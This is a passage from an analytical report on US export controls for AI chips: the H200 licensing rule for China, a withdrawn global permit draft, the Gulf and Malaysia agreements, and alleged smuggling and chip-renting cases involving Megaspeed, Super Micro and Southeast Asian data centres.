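Outside the Gulf deals, the administration has tried to attach export security to wider agreements. The best known is Pax Silica, a State Department initiative on the supply of minerals, chips and computing power for AI. Its first members signed a declaration in Washington in December 2025. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* says the UAE signed on 14 January 2026 and lists Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom, Australia, Singapore, Israel and the Netherlands as other participants. In November 2026, Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact as Nvidia crisis clouds* reported that Israel, the UAE and Qatar had signed an AI pact with Washington.

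Joining Pax Silica does not exempt a country from chip licences. The UAE still needed them for six months after it signed, and BIS put Singapore, another member, on the November 2026 list of diversion risks. Members may find it easier to negotiate with Washington, and G42 hopes other members will copy its monitoring system. But the group has no common licence policy that a chip buyer could rely on.

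### The American AI Exports Program

Under the American AI Exports Program, which President Trump created by executive order in July 2025, the government helps groups of US companies sell "full-stack" AI packages abroad. These packages include everything from chips and data storage to models, security and applications. On 16 March 2026 the Commerce Department invited companies to submit proposals during a 90-day period starting on 1 April, according to Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026).

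A "pre-set" consortium must cover every layer and have a package ready to sell anywhere. An "on-demand" consortium forms for one project and supplies only what that project needs, so smaller companies can take part. The Commerce Secretary chooses the consortia in consultation with other departments, including State and Energy.

The programme approves sellers, and the executive order requires their packages to comply with US export controls, so a consortium selling to Saudi Arabia would still need a licence approving the buyer of the chips. A package could reduce diversion if the American companies also operate the data centre and check its customers. If they deliver the equipment and leave, the buyer has the same opportunities as any other owner to resell the chips or rent them out.

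### The clause in Malaysia's trade agreement

The United States and Malaysia signed an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade on 26 October 2025. In it, Malaysia agreed to cooperate in controlling sensitive technology, align itself with US export controls and keep its companies from undermining them. In return, Malaysia received better tariff treatment rather than a quota of chips.

On paper, this clause goes further than the UAE's publicly known commitments, since it covers all of Malaysia's companies and not just a few approved data centres. But it is much vaguer about enforcement, and does not require anyone to inspect a data centre, count its servers or identify the customers who rent them. About a year after signing, Malaysia was on the same BIS list as Singapore.

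## Two designs of early 2026: conditional sales to China and a withdrawn global rule

On 15 January 2026, two months after approving chips for G42 and Humain, the Trump administration dropped the presumption of denial for applications to sell Nvidia's H200 to companies in China. In late February the Commerce Department sent other agencies a draft rule that would have required US permission for AI chip exports to almost every country, including allies. It withdrew the draft on 13 March.

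### Case-by-case review for the H200

President Trump announced the change in December 2025, after a summit with Xi Jinping. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had lobbied for months before BIS wrote the change into a rule, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, a chip qualifies if it has a TPP below 21,000, exchanges data with its memory at less than 6,500 gigabytes per second, and was on sale in the United States when the rule came out. The memory limit matters because TPP measures only arithmetic. The H200, at about 15,800 TPP, is well within the TPP limit. AMD's MI325X, at about 20,900, only just qualifies, and Nvidia's B200, at 36,000, does not.

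The new review policy covers only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS kept its presumption of denial for chips shipped to China from anywhere else and for chips sent to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries. Alibaba could therefore get case-by-case review for H200s in Hangzhou but not for the same chips in Malaysia. This arrangement directed all lawful sales through one channel that BIS could supervise, although it looks odd in a system meant to keep chips out of China.

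### What the exporter must certify

Applicants have to make nine certifications to get case-by-case review. Without them, BIS goes back to a presumption of denial.

The rule limits a chip model's exports to China and Macau, measured in computing power, to 50% of what American customers have received for use in the United States since the model went on sale. If Nvidia had supplied 1.2 million H200s to American data centres, it could send up to 600,000 to China. A chip designed only for China, like Nvidia's earlier A800 and H800, would have no allowance. But there is no fixed cap on the computing power China can receive, and the H200 allowance grows with every H200 sold in America.

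The exporter must also show that sales to China will not delay any American customer's order for any of its advanced chips, or divert factory capacity from chips for American users. A company with a waiting list in the United States could hardly meet this requirement if it were applied literally. The requirement is also hard to check, because BIS would have to know what TSMC would have produced if Nvidia had not ordered H200s for China. BIS promised to confirm the certifications routinely, using "any methods it deems appropriate".

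Several certifications concern who uses the chips. Military and intelligence users, weapons programmes and companies on the Entity List may not receive the chips or use them remotely. The buyer must describe how it screens its customers and secures the site. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must give BIS a list of the intended remote users from China, Macau, Belarus, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela.

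A Chinese cloud company may rent H200s to ordinary Chinese businesses, but it must not transfer models trained on the chips to anyone the licence application did not name, unless BIS agrees. Read literally, this condition would stop a cloud company from releasing such a model for anyone to download. The exporter depends on the Chinese buyer for most of this information, and the buyer has little reason to report a customer that would make it lose the licence.

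Finally, an independent laboratory in the United States must test every shipment before export, though it may test only a sample of the chips. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial interest in the sale. It confirms the chip's TPP, memory and connection speeds. This testing could catch an exporter that labeled a faster chip as an H200, but it cannot show who will use the chips in China.

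### The 25% payment

In his announcement of 8 December, Trump described a revenue-sharing agreement under which the US government would receive 25%. The government collects this share as an import duty, possibly because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and the chips must enter the United States for testing before they can go to China. A presidential proclamation placed a 25% duty on imports of such chips, also from 15 January (Flanagan, Strosnider and colleagues, 2026, *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports*). The duty does not apply to chips imported to build up the American technology supply chain.

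The Gulf states promised to invest in the United States in return for chips. The payment on H200s is simpler, because the US government gets money with each shipment and the rule includes no promises from China's government. AsiaOne says Washington and Beijing negotiated the arrangement, but the conditions BIS wrote are for exporters and their customers. The arrangement is specific to China, the country that the controls on diversion are meant to exclude.

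The revenue from the duty doesn't fund anything that would make diversion less likely. The duty also gives the US government a financial interest in approving more sales. However, the $2.4 billion of chips that Nvidia reported for one quarter would bring in only about $600 million if customs valued them at their sale price.

### What BIS approved

On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a legal power to publish some normally confidential licence applications, as the committee announced in *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). By 11 May BIS had approved 879,868 chips for Chinese companies across 21 applications, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had requested. The approvals began in December 2025, according to Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To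 China In Six Months* (2026), so some may predate the January rule.

The table shows the buyers named in EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). They account for 572,000 of the chips.

| Buyer | Nvidia chips | AMD chips |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 75,000 | 75,000, through a subsidiary |
| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000, through a subsidiary |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | |
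| Kuaishou | | 75,000 |
| DiDi | | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | |
| BYD | 4,000 | |

The repeated figure of 75,000 was probably a cap. In March, Bloomberg's *US Mulls Capping Nvidia H200 Sales at 75,000 per Chinese Buyer* (2026) reported that officials were considering that limit for each company, with AMD's chips counting towards it. If they adopted it, they did not count subsidiaries together with their parent companies, because ByteDance and Tencent each got 150,000 chips including those for their subsidiaries. The AI Diffusion Rule had applied its limit for small orders to each ultimate parent company to prevent buyers from getting more chips through subsidiaries.

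With AMD's chips counted at their higher TPP, the approvals total about a million H100-equivalents. That is about 20 times what the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed India under its country cap, and almost as much as Qatar can receive through 2028. China's economy is much larger than either country's, but the quantity is still remarkably high for a country under a US arms embargo.

Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD are on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged links to the Chinese military. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) notes that the Pentagon added some buyers to the list only after BIS had approved their licences. The January rule excludes military users and companies on the Entity List, but it does not mention the Pentagon's list. BIS could therefore approve sales to Tencent under its own conditions if it accepted that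 the chips would have civilian uses.

Accounts differ on how careful the review was. Nvidia says the review took more than half a year and led to strict conditions and limited volumes. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster. Both accounts could be true, since pressure from superiors is often a response to a slow review.

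### What reached China

The published records are marked "Approved, not shipped". On 14 July Kessler told Congress there had been only "minimal exports" of H200s to China, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

The main obstacle was China's government, which wanted to reduce dependence on American technology. It reportedly told companies early on that it would approve H200 imports only in special cases, such as for research institutions. In August, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent. By then, China was reviewing imports case by case, and most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland.

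Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales of licensed H200-generation products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, about 2% of its data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion. If an H200 cost $30,000, that would be 80,000 chips. On 17 November Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, said Nvidia was no longer shipping these products to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

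Unnamed sources gave a much larger number. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story, reported that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. Several major Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000.

The stockpile figure is hard to reconcile with the others. Excluding AMD's chips, the approvals the committee published cover at most about 580,000 Nvidia chips, so nearly every chip Nvidia was licensed to sell by May would have to be in Hong Kong. Also, $2.4 billion would not pay for 600,000 H200s, since that would be only $4,000 each. BIS may have approved more chips after May, and Nvidia may not yet have counted some of them as sold. Until someone publishes delivery data, it is safer to rely on the sales figure.

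Beijing's caution weakens one argument for the sales, that they would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. China's government evidently saw that dependence as a risk. According to a report cited by AsiaOne, it planned to allow fewer than 200,000 H200s in total, for training models, and wanted companies to use Chinese chips for inference. Meanwhile, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent reportedly turned to another source of computing power that complies with the export rules, ordering more than 3 million of Nvidia's weaker RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards.

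Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that no further limits on older Nvidia chips were needed. BIS said that the January rule still governed its decisions (Huamani and Rugaber, 2026, *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*). So the licensing policy remains in force even though Nvidia has stopped shipping.

### The effect on smuggling

A lawful supply should make smuggling less profitable, because a company that can order H200s from Nvidia does not have to pay a smuggler's premium. But this applies only to buyers that BIS approves and chips of the H200's class. A Chinese military laboratory still has to smuggle, as does anyone who wants a B200. The 25% duty also raises the price of the lawful chips, so a trader who buys H200s in Malaysia and moves them to China illegally can sell them for less.

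So far the incentive has grown. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (roughly $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, cost more than 20 million yuan. If those servers also held eight chips, each with the B200's 36,000 TPP, buyers were paying nearly 50% more per unit of TPP for a chip they could not get lawfully. Part of that premium may reflect the newer chips' better memory and efficiency.

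These prices come from one unnamed person. Demand for AI computing rose sharply and Beijing kept out most of the lawful chips, so the prices do not show that the January rule failed. The H200's price might have fallen if Beijing had allowed more imports. US approvals alone cannot remove the smuggler's profit while Beijing restricts lawful imports.

The rule also makes smuggled H200s harder to recognise. Before it, a large group of H200s in a Chinese data centre was a strong sign that someone had broken US law. Now investigators would have to trace individual chips to find out whether they were exported under a licence. Licensed sales may also involve untrustworthy intermediaries. The House Foreign Affairs Committee says Nvidia's licence applications included requests to use "possible chip-smuggling fronts" to help make the sales. Nvidia replied that its limited shipments were legal and authorised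 by BIS.

Even if the policy reduced smuggling, China could end up with more computing power. A licensed sale to Tencent does not count as diversion, because the rules no longer exclude that buyer. If 75,000 licensed chips replaced 10,000 smuggled ones, diversion would fall while Tencent's computing power rose. In return, the United States gets some information about where the chips are and who uses them, and a chance to refuse the most dangerous buyers.

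### A draft that sorted orders by size

On 26 February 2026 the White House office that reviews regulations listed a rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation" as pending. It was meant to replace the AI Diffusion Rule, for which BIS had promised a replacement nine months earlier. Bloomberg's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) reported that the new rule would require US permission for almost all exports of AI chips.

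The Commerce Department never published the text, so outsiders know its contents only through Reuters and Bloomberg. TrendForce's *U.S. Reportedly Mulls Tiered AI Chip Export Rules, 200K+ Units Need Investment* (2026) presents both accounts. The table combines them and assumes that all the chips are GB300s, at about 60,000 TPP each.

| Size of order | H100-equivalents | Reported terms |
|---|---|---|
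| Up to about 1,000 chips | 3,800 | Simplified review, with some exemptions |
| Up to 100,000 | 379,000 | Assurances from the buyer's government to the US government |
| Close to 200,000 | Nearly 758,000 | Possible visits to the site by US export control officials |
| 200,000 or more | 758,000 or more | Commitments from the host government on security, investment in US data centres or both |

The Reuters and Bloomberg accounts agree on the main thresholds but differ in emphasis and on some details. Reuters stressed that even orders below 1,000 chips could need a licence, while Bloomberg stressed that the review would be light. Both could be right if the draft required a licence but offered exemptions. Reuters reported that, to get an exemption, the chipmaker would have to monitor the chips after export and the buyer would have to run software that stopped the chips from being linked into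 a large cluster.

The accounts are harder to reconcile on the top tier. Reuters reporters Alper and Nellis wrote that foreign countries might have to invest in American AI data centres or give security guarantees. In Bloomberg's version they would have to do both, and only allies could qualify. Bloomberg also specified that the threshold applied to more than 200,000 GB300s owned by one company in one country, while Reuters wrote only of exports of 200,000 chips or more. The reporters may have seen different versions of the rule, or one of them may have simplified it. A government that could promise tight security but had little money to invest would have fared far better under the rule as Reuters described it.

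A data centre with 200,000 GB300s would need about 400 megawatts, at 2 kilowatts per chip. Few companies would own one outside the United States. TrendForce mentions the British company Nscale, which planned to supply about 200,000 chips to Microsoft at four sites in the United States and Europe. Under Bloomberg's version, Nscale would probably have stayed below the top threshold, because the chips would be spread over several countries.

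### Bargaining inside a global rule

The draft's tiers were based on order size. France and Poland would have started from the same position, which addressed the complaint that the AI Diffusion Rule divided Europe. But a French company that wanted 250,000 GB300s would have needed its government to negotiate with the US government, whereas under the AI Diffusion Rule it could have bought them without a licence.

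Under the draft rule, larger orders would have led to bilateral deals. The draft specified the threshold at which a buyer's government had to become involved, but not what Washington would then ask for. It required "matching" investment without setting a ratio, so a country could not have calculated how much it would need to invest to get its chips. In the UAE's deal, by contrast, the governments had said that the American data centres would be as large as the Emirati ones.

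In a post on X on 5 March, the Commerce Department described internal discussions about formalising the approach it had used with Saudi Arabia and the UAE, and ruled out a return to the AI Diffusion Rule, according to Republic World's *US Commerce Department Withdraws Planned Rule on AI Chip Exports* (2026). The draft rule would have turned that approach into a standing system, in which the US government could ask for investment whenever a foreign buyer wanted a large enough number of chips.

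Order size is a sensible measure of how much a foreign data centre could shift computing power away from the United States, but it is a weaker measure of diversion risk, because the largest sites are the easiest to inspect and smugglers can work with small orders. Ten shell companies ordering 900 GB300s each would together have obtained about 34,000 H100-equivalents under the lightest class of review.

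The draft would still have been stricter than the rules BIS was enforcing at the time. Monitoring after export could have revealed chips that moved to China. The software meant to prevent large clusters would have made small orders less useful for training a leading model, if buyers could not remove it. It would have limited inference much less, since inference often needs only a few chips at a time.

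### The withdrawal

On 13 March the government's website changed to show that the review had ended and the Commerce Department had withdrawn the rule. Bloomberg's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reported that the update included no explanation. An unnamed US official said the rule "was always a draft and remains a draft" and that all the reported discussions had been preliminary.

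The only reported explanation for the withdrawal came from a former official, who told Reuters that it probably reflected differing views within the administration on how to lead in AI while protecting national security. This is plausible because the administration had criticised the AI Diffusion Rule as a burden on companies and then drafted another worldwide licence requirement. But the explanation is one person's inference, and no official has confirmed it.

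Withdrawing the global rule initially left enforcement as it had been since May 2025. Buyers in Poland or Malaysia that had no Chinese parent company could keep ordering chips without a licence, and their governments had no chip allowance to negotiate over.

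## How chips and computing power were diverted: cases and estimates

Most of the public evidence of diversion comes from Southeast Asia. US prosecutors allege that smugglers moved billions of dollars' worth of AI servers to China, mainly through Malaysia, Singapore and Taiwan, where local companies could buy chips without a licence. Chinese companies also rented many chips in the region's data centres. US rules mostly allowed such rentals until November 2026. Courts have not yet tested most of the smuggling allegations, and nobody has a reliable count of the chips involved.

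### Smuggling

In August 2025 federal prosecutors in Los Angeles charged two Chinese nationals living in California with shipping Nvidia chips to China through freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia. According to *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026), a paper on verifying where chips are, the alleged exports ran from October 2022 to July 2025 and were reportedly worth tens of millions of dollars. If the charges are right, the shipments began in the same month as the first controls.

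A larger case followed on 1 October 2026, when federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer, a California company that sells servers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026) values the allegedly smuggled servers at over $300 million. The indictment covers 2023 and 2024 and charges Lui with smuggling, conspiring to violate export controls and conspiring to launder money. An FBI official said the buyer was allegedly the Chinese government.

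Prosecutors say the servers went through Malaysia and Singapore under false documents that named permitted buyers (Kovar, 2026, *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*). Between January and October 2024, two shipping companies based in Malaysia paid Earthmade more than $176 million. In May 2025, after these payments, BIS added large orders from freight companies to its list of warning signs.

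Kovar describes one order of 27 servers, for about $7.6 million, which Lui allegedly sent to Kuala Lumpur. An accomplice reportedly admitted later to an official in Malaysia that the servers had gone on to a buyer in China. At that price, about $281,000 per server, $300 million would buy roughly 1,070 servers, or 8,500 chips if each held eight. The real number is uncertain because the servers contained a mix of A100s, H100s and high-end gaming cards.

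The largest case concerns Super Micro, a California company that builds servers with Nvidia chips. In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged three people associated with the company over servers worth $2.5 billion. Kovar reports that the servers were allegedly assembled in the United States and shipped through Taiwan to another company, where workers repackaged them for China. At the Earthmade price, $2.5 billion would buy about 8,900 servers, or 71,000 chips. That is more than the 50,000 H100s that the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed a middle-group country under its three-year cap.

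On 8 December 2026 prosecutors added a fourth defendant, the Chinese businessman Shuwei Shao. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) says the defendants acted partly on behalf of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, and its customers.

Super Micro co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial, according to The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S'pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026). Ting-Wei Sun, a former contractor, pleaded guilty in October. The other two defendants, Shao and former sales manager Ruei-Tsang Chang, are fugitives. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, which blames "three rogue individuals" for getting around its checks.

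Sun's guilty plea is stronger evidence than an indictment alone, but it does not establish the $2.5 billion figure or what the other defendants did.

Malaysia and Singapore have also stepped up their investigations. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reported charges in November 2026 against a Chinese national over 917 smuggled servers.

### False buyers

Smugglers often need a false buyer too, because the manufacturer or reseller will ask who the servers are for. Earthmade allegedly named false end users on its paperwork. In the Super Micro case, Attorney General Todd Blanche said Shao had used front companies to hide that orders were for Megaspeed and customers in China. One of Shao's companies makes components for Chinese missile and radar systems, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). If prosecutors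 prove that such a company's customers received the servers, the case would involve the kind of military use that BIS cited as its reason for the controls.

The Korea Times also reports an allegation that the conspirators used dummy servers to pass US inspections after the real ones had gone to China. This raises doubts about any system that relies on visits to the buyer's site, including the inspections in later licences.

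In Singapore, prosecutors have charged four people and four companies in an investigation of servers that may have contained controlled Nvidia chips. The latest charges, reported in July 2026, are for fraud and money laundering (Hsiao, 2026, *Singapore files additional fraud and money laundering charges in Nvidia-linked server case*). US export rules are not Singaporean law, but lying to a supplier about who will use its servers can still be a crime in Singapore.

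Nvidia's sales channels make false customers hard to spot. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, explain that some customers buy from Nvidia or a server company, while others buy from one of many small resellers around the world. A few large distributors supply those resellers. Nvidia and the server companies are generally liable for a reseller's diversion only if they knew of the plan or ignored warning signs, and a reseller with a plausible story may not give any.

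US export rules apply to foreign resellers. BIS can fine them without another government's help, but the Justice Department usually needs a foreign government to hand over a suspect before it can try them. Two of the four defendants in the Super Micro case remain out of reach of US prosecutors.

### How many chips?

Nobody counts smuggled chips, so the estimates combine known deals with assumptions about the rest.

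| Figure | Period | Basis | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips, with a central estimate of 140,000 | 2024 | Inference by the Center for a New American Security from reported smuggling and other indirect evidence | The range is very wide |
| At least $1 billion of Nvidia chips | Three months to July 2025 | Sales contracts, company filings and interviews, reported by the Financial Times | Gives a value, so the number of chips depends on the price |
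| "Billions of dollars' worth" of chips | Cases brought between January 2025 and mid-November 2026 | Justice Department allegations against 17 defendants in six investigations | Includes only what investigators found, and courts have not tested most of it |

The Earthmade case makes the bottom of the 2024 range look too low. Earthmade received $176 million in the first ten months of 2024, enough to buy about 625 servers at about $281,000 each, or 5,000 chips if each server held eight. That one company would account for half of the lowest estimate for all smuggling that year. The Super Micro case also suggests that the estimate is too low, although much of that scheme may have taken place in 2025.

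Rajaraman and colleagues cite the $1 billion figure as evidence that controls on sales do not show where chips end up. At the Earthmade price, it would represent about 28,000 chips over three months, or 114,000 a year if the trade continued at the same rate. The annual figure is close to the central estimate for 2024, but both depend heavily on what traders tell journalists and researchers, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Smuggled chips also tend to cost more than lawful ones, which would reduce the number of chips. If many were B200s, however, the total computing power would be higher, since each has more than twice that of an H100.

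The third figure comes from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice on Megaspeed* (2026). It is the most recent of the three, but it depends on enforcement as much as on smuggling, so the total would rise if prosecutors worked harder, even if smugglers moved fewer chips.

BIS had approved the sale of about 880,000 chips to Chinese companies by May 2026. If the Chinese government had let all of them in, lawful sales would have been about six times the central estimate of the number smuggled in 2024.

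### What Megaspeed bought

Megaspeed rents out computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. The best evidence of its business is a set of internal records that Reuters obtained, described in The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026). The records contain 110 entries from 2024 and 2025, totalling about $13.3 billion.

The entries in Megaspeed's records total $13.3 billion, but the company spent much less than that on chips, because the entries also include customers' deposits, loans, data centre leases and overlapping transactions. AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026), whose title gives the total in Singapore dollars, describes the whole sum as contracts for Nvidia hardware.

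The largest equipment orders came from Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's subsidiary in Malaysia. The seller was Aivres Systems, a California company with ownership links to Inspur, a Chinese server maker that has been on the Entity List since 2023. Chip counts in the table are based on an assumed eight chips in each H100 or H200 server and 72 in each GB300 module.

| Order | Price | Chips | H100-equivalents |
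|---|---|---|---|
| 3,450 H100 servers, in two orders | $843 million | 27,600 | 27,600 |
| 3,066 H200 servers, in two orders | $746 million | 24,500 | 24,500 |
| 249 GB300 modules, with components | $940 million | 17,900 | 68,000 |
| Total | $2.5 billion | 70,000 | 120,000 |

If Aivres delivered everything, one group of companies received more than twice as much computing power in Malaysia as the AI Diffusion Rule's country cap would have allowed over three years. The total would also be nearly as much as the 133,000 H100-equivalents that BIS licensed for G42 after months of talks between governments.

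Under the rules BIS was enforcing, Speedmatrix needed a licence for these orders only if Megaspeed had a parent company in China. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) reports that BIS lists "7Road International" as another name for Megaspeed's companies in Singapore and Thailand, and 7Road is also the name of a Chinese games company. Reuters could not establish whether the companies obtained any licences they needed.

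### Where the chips are

In May 2025 Megaspeed recorded a seven-year, $897 million agreement with the Malaysian company YTL for 96 megawatts of data centre capacity. It also had smaller leases in Malaysia, a project in Indonesia and a plan to install 85 racks of GB200 servers in Bangkok. A proposed deal for another 100 megawatts in Malaysia followed in August.

The chips in the table would need about 110 megawatts, assuming 1.4 kilowatts per H100 and 2 kilowatts per GB300, as for other sites. The leases therefore fit the orders reasonably well, which suggests that Megaspeed meant to run many of the chips in Southeast Asia. A company that planned to send everything to China would have no reason to pay for so much space. But Megaspeed could also have had some servers sent to China, as prosecutors allege.

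Reuters could not establish which orders suppliers had filled or who had used all the equipment. Tom's Hardware reported in November 2026 that the company at the centre of the controversy had announced an audit to account for all its restricted chips. The audit would be far more useful if an outsider checked that the chips were real and working, given the allegation about dummy servers.

### Alibaba's part

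Megaspeed's main customer in the records is Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company owned by Alibaba. Two entries from March 2025 show refundable deposits of $2.12 billion for 615 computing modules and $1.52 billion for 440. Both amend an agreement for computing services that runs until March 2028, so the deposits may overlap.

Several of Megaspeed's purchases seem to match Apex's contracts. Speedmatrix ordered 2,248 H200 servers, and another agreement with Apex covers 2,248 computing modules. A further agreement, worth $1.1 billion, adds 44,820 petaflops of computing capacity (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second). Nvidia's GB300 performs about 2.5 petaflops in a dense 16-bit format, and at that rate 249 modules of 72 chips provide exactly 44,820. These matches are hard to explain as coincidence, but they do not prove that Apex used the same machines.

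The size of the deposits also blurs the difference between renting chips and buying them. Apex's deposits were about $3.4 million per module. Megaspeed's GB300 modules cost it about $3.8 million each with components, though Apex's contracts may have covered a different model. A customer that pays most of a machine's price in advance has largely financed the purchase, even if another company owns the machine.

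Since November 2023, subsidiaries of Chinese companies had needed a licence to buy such chips in Singapore or Malaysia. By renting the chips from Megaspeed, Apex could get the computing power without buying them. Officials might argue that Megaspeed was buying on Apex's behalf, but nobody has charged either company with that.

InternetUA's *Чипи Nvidia на $13,3 млрд для клієнтів із Китаю* (2026), a Ukrainian-language summary of the Reuters investigation, says Apex paid Megaspeed and other contractors about $4.2 billion in advance. It adds the records do not show whether Chinese companies used the chips remotely, or that any equipment reached China. Alibaba says Apex never violated US export restrictions.

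### What officials knew, and when

The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, according to its joint statement with the Justice Department. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents visited Megaspeed with Singaporean police and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. Super Micro says it had stopped doing business with Megaspeed in February.

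Yet Megaspeed placed its largest order with Aivres, $804 million for the 249 GB300 modules, in July 2025. Nvidia's refusal to sell could not prevent that order because Megaspeed was buying from Aivres instead. An Entity List entry would have made every supplier apply for a licence, but BIS did not add Megaspeed until November 2026, 17 months after the visit. EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026) reports that Senator Maria Cantwell has challenged the Commerce Department's handling of the case.

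Megaspeed already knew from the visit in June 2025 that it was under suspicion, so protecting the criminal investigation is a possible but weaker explanation for why officials waited.

The listing covers seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, including Speedmatrix and Apex. BIS will review licence applications for them with a presumption of denial. BIS said it listed them because of a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diversion, as quoted in *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). Bot Mutiny points out that BIS does not claim in the rule that any diversion took place. BIS can list a company on the basis of risk, without having to prove what happened as prosecutors must.

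The indictment of 8 December also alleges that Shao financed the purchase of servers for Megaspeed and its customers and coordinated their shipment to China. Prosecutors have not charged Megaspeed, which said in November that its business was lawful and that it had systems for complying with US export controls. US officials have accused its former chief executive of links to Chinese intelligence, an accusation China denies. Singapore's police found no offence but gave her a warning and barred her from returning to Singapore, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Investigations there continue.

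Congress is asking what Nvidia knew about any diversion of chips by Megaspeed. Jensen Huang's resignation as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026, and his return within two weeks, drew lawmakers' attention to the company's relationship with Megaspeed. In early December, about a week before the new indictment, Huang told Congress that he had seen no evidence of diversion by Megaspeed.

Nvidia says it is cooperating with the government. In Stanciuc (2026), *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its ‘policy is to comply’*, it says its policy is to follow the rules. It has also delayed its quarterly report while it examines possible export control violations and reviews what it has told investors. The delay shows that the company does not consider the matter settled, though it is not an admission.

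### Chinese companies renting chips abroad

Megaspeed's contracts with Apex were part of a much larger market. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, writes that Chinese companies dominate the rental market for computing power in Southeast Asia.

The New York Times found from investment filings, trade records and industry data that companies with some Chinese ownership or Chinese customers had built at least 29 of the 85 large data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand (Faisal, 2026, *US Money and Nvidia Chips Built China's AI Hub in Southeast Asia*). ByteDance and Alibaba were among the customers. American banks, hedge funds and pension managers had invested nearly $7.5 billion in companies with ties to China that build, supply or run data centres in the region.

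The count of 29 is broad because it includes companies with only a minority Chinese investor and data centres that have one Chinese customer but may rent most of their chips to others. It also does not measure the size of each site, so a third of the data centres could hold much more or much less than a third of the chips.

ByteDance was projected to lease 628 megawatts of electrical capacity in Malaysia by 2027, according to Harithas's assessment of the AI Diffusion Rule. If used only for H100s, that capacity would support about 450,000 of them, more than three times the central estimate of chips smuggled into China in 2024. But this is a forecast, and ByteDance may use some of the capacity for other equipment or for services outside China.

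The evidence for Alibaba is more concrete because it comes from contracts. If each of the 615 modules in Apex's larger deposit was a rack of 72 chips, that deposit alone covers about 44,000 Blackwell chips. At the B200's 36,000 TPP, they would have the computing power of about 100,000 H100s.

*US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that BIS was mapping how Chinese AI companies lawfully rented Nvidia chips overseas, after the release of the Chinese model Kimi K3 drew attention to the practice. Until then, the US government had published no estimate of how much computing power Chinese customers were renting. A data centre did not have to tell BIS who its customers were unless a licence or special approval required it.

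Chinese companies anticipated the limits on remote access. On 12 November 2026, a week before BIS imposed them, AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) cited three people who said Chinese companies were hurrying to rent capacity abroad. The report gives no quantities, but it suggests these customers lacked an equally good source of chips at home.

### Which countries needed a licence

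Smuggling the chips to China was illegal by any route, but buying them in a transit country could be legal. The table shows whether a local company without a Chinese parent needed a licence to buy the chips in each country, under the rules BIS was enforcing.

| Case | Alleged value | Countries on the way | Licence for a local buyer? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles, 2022 to 2025 | Tens of millions of dollars | Singapore and Malaysia | No | Two people charged |
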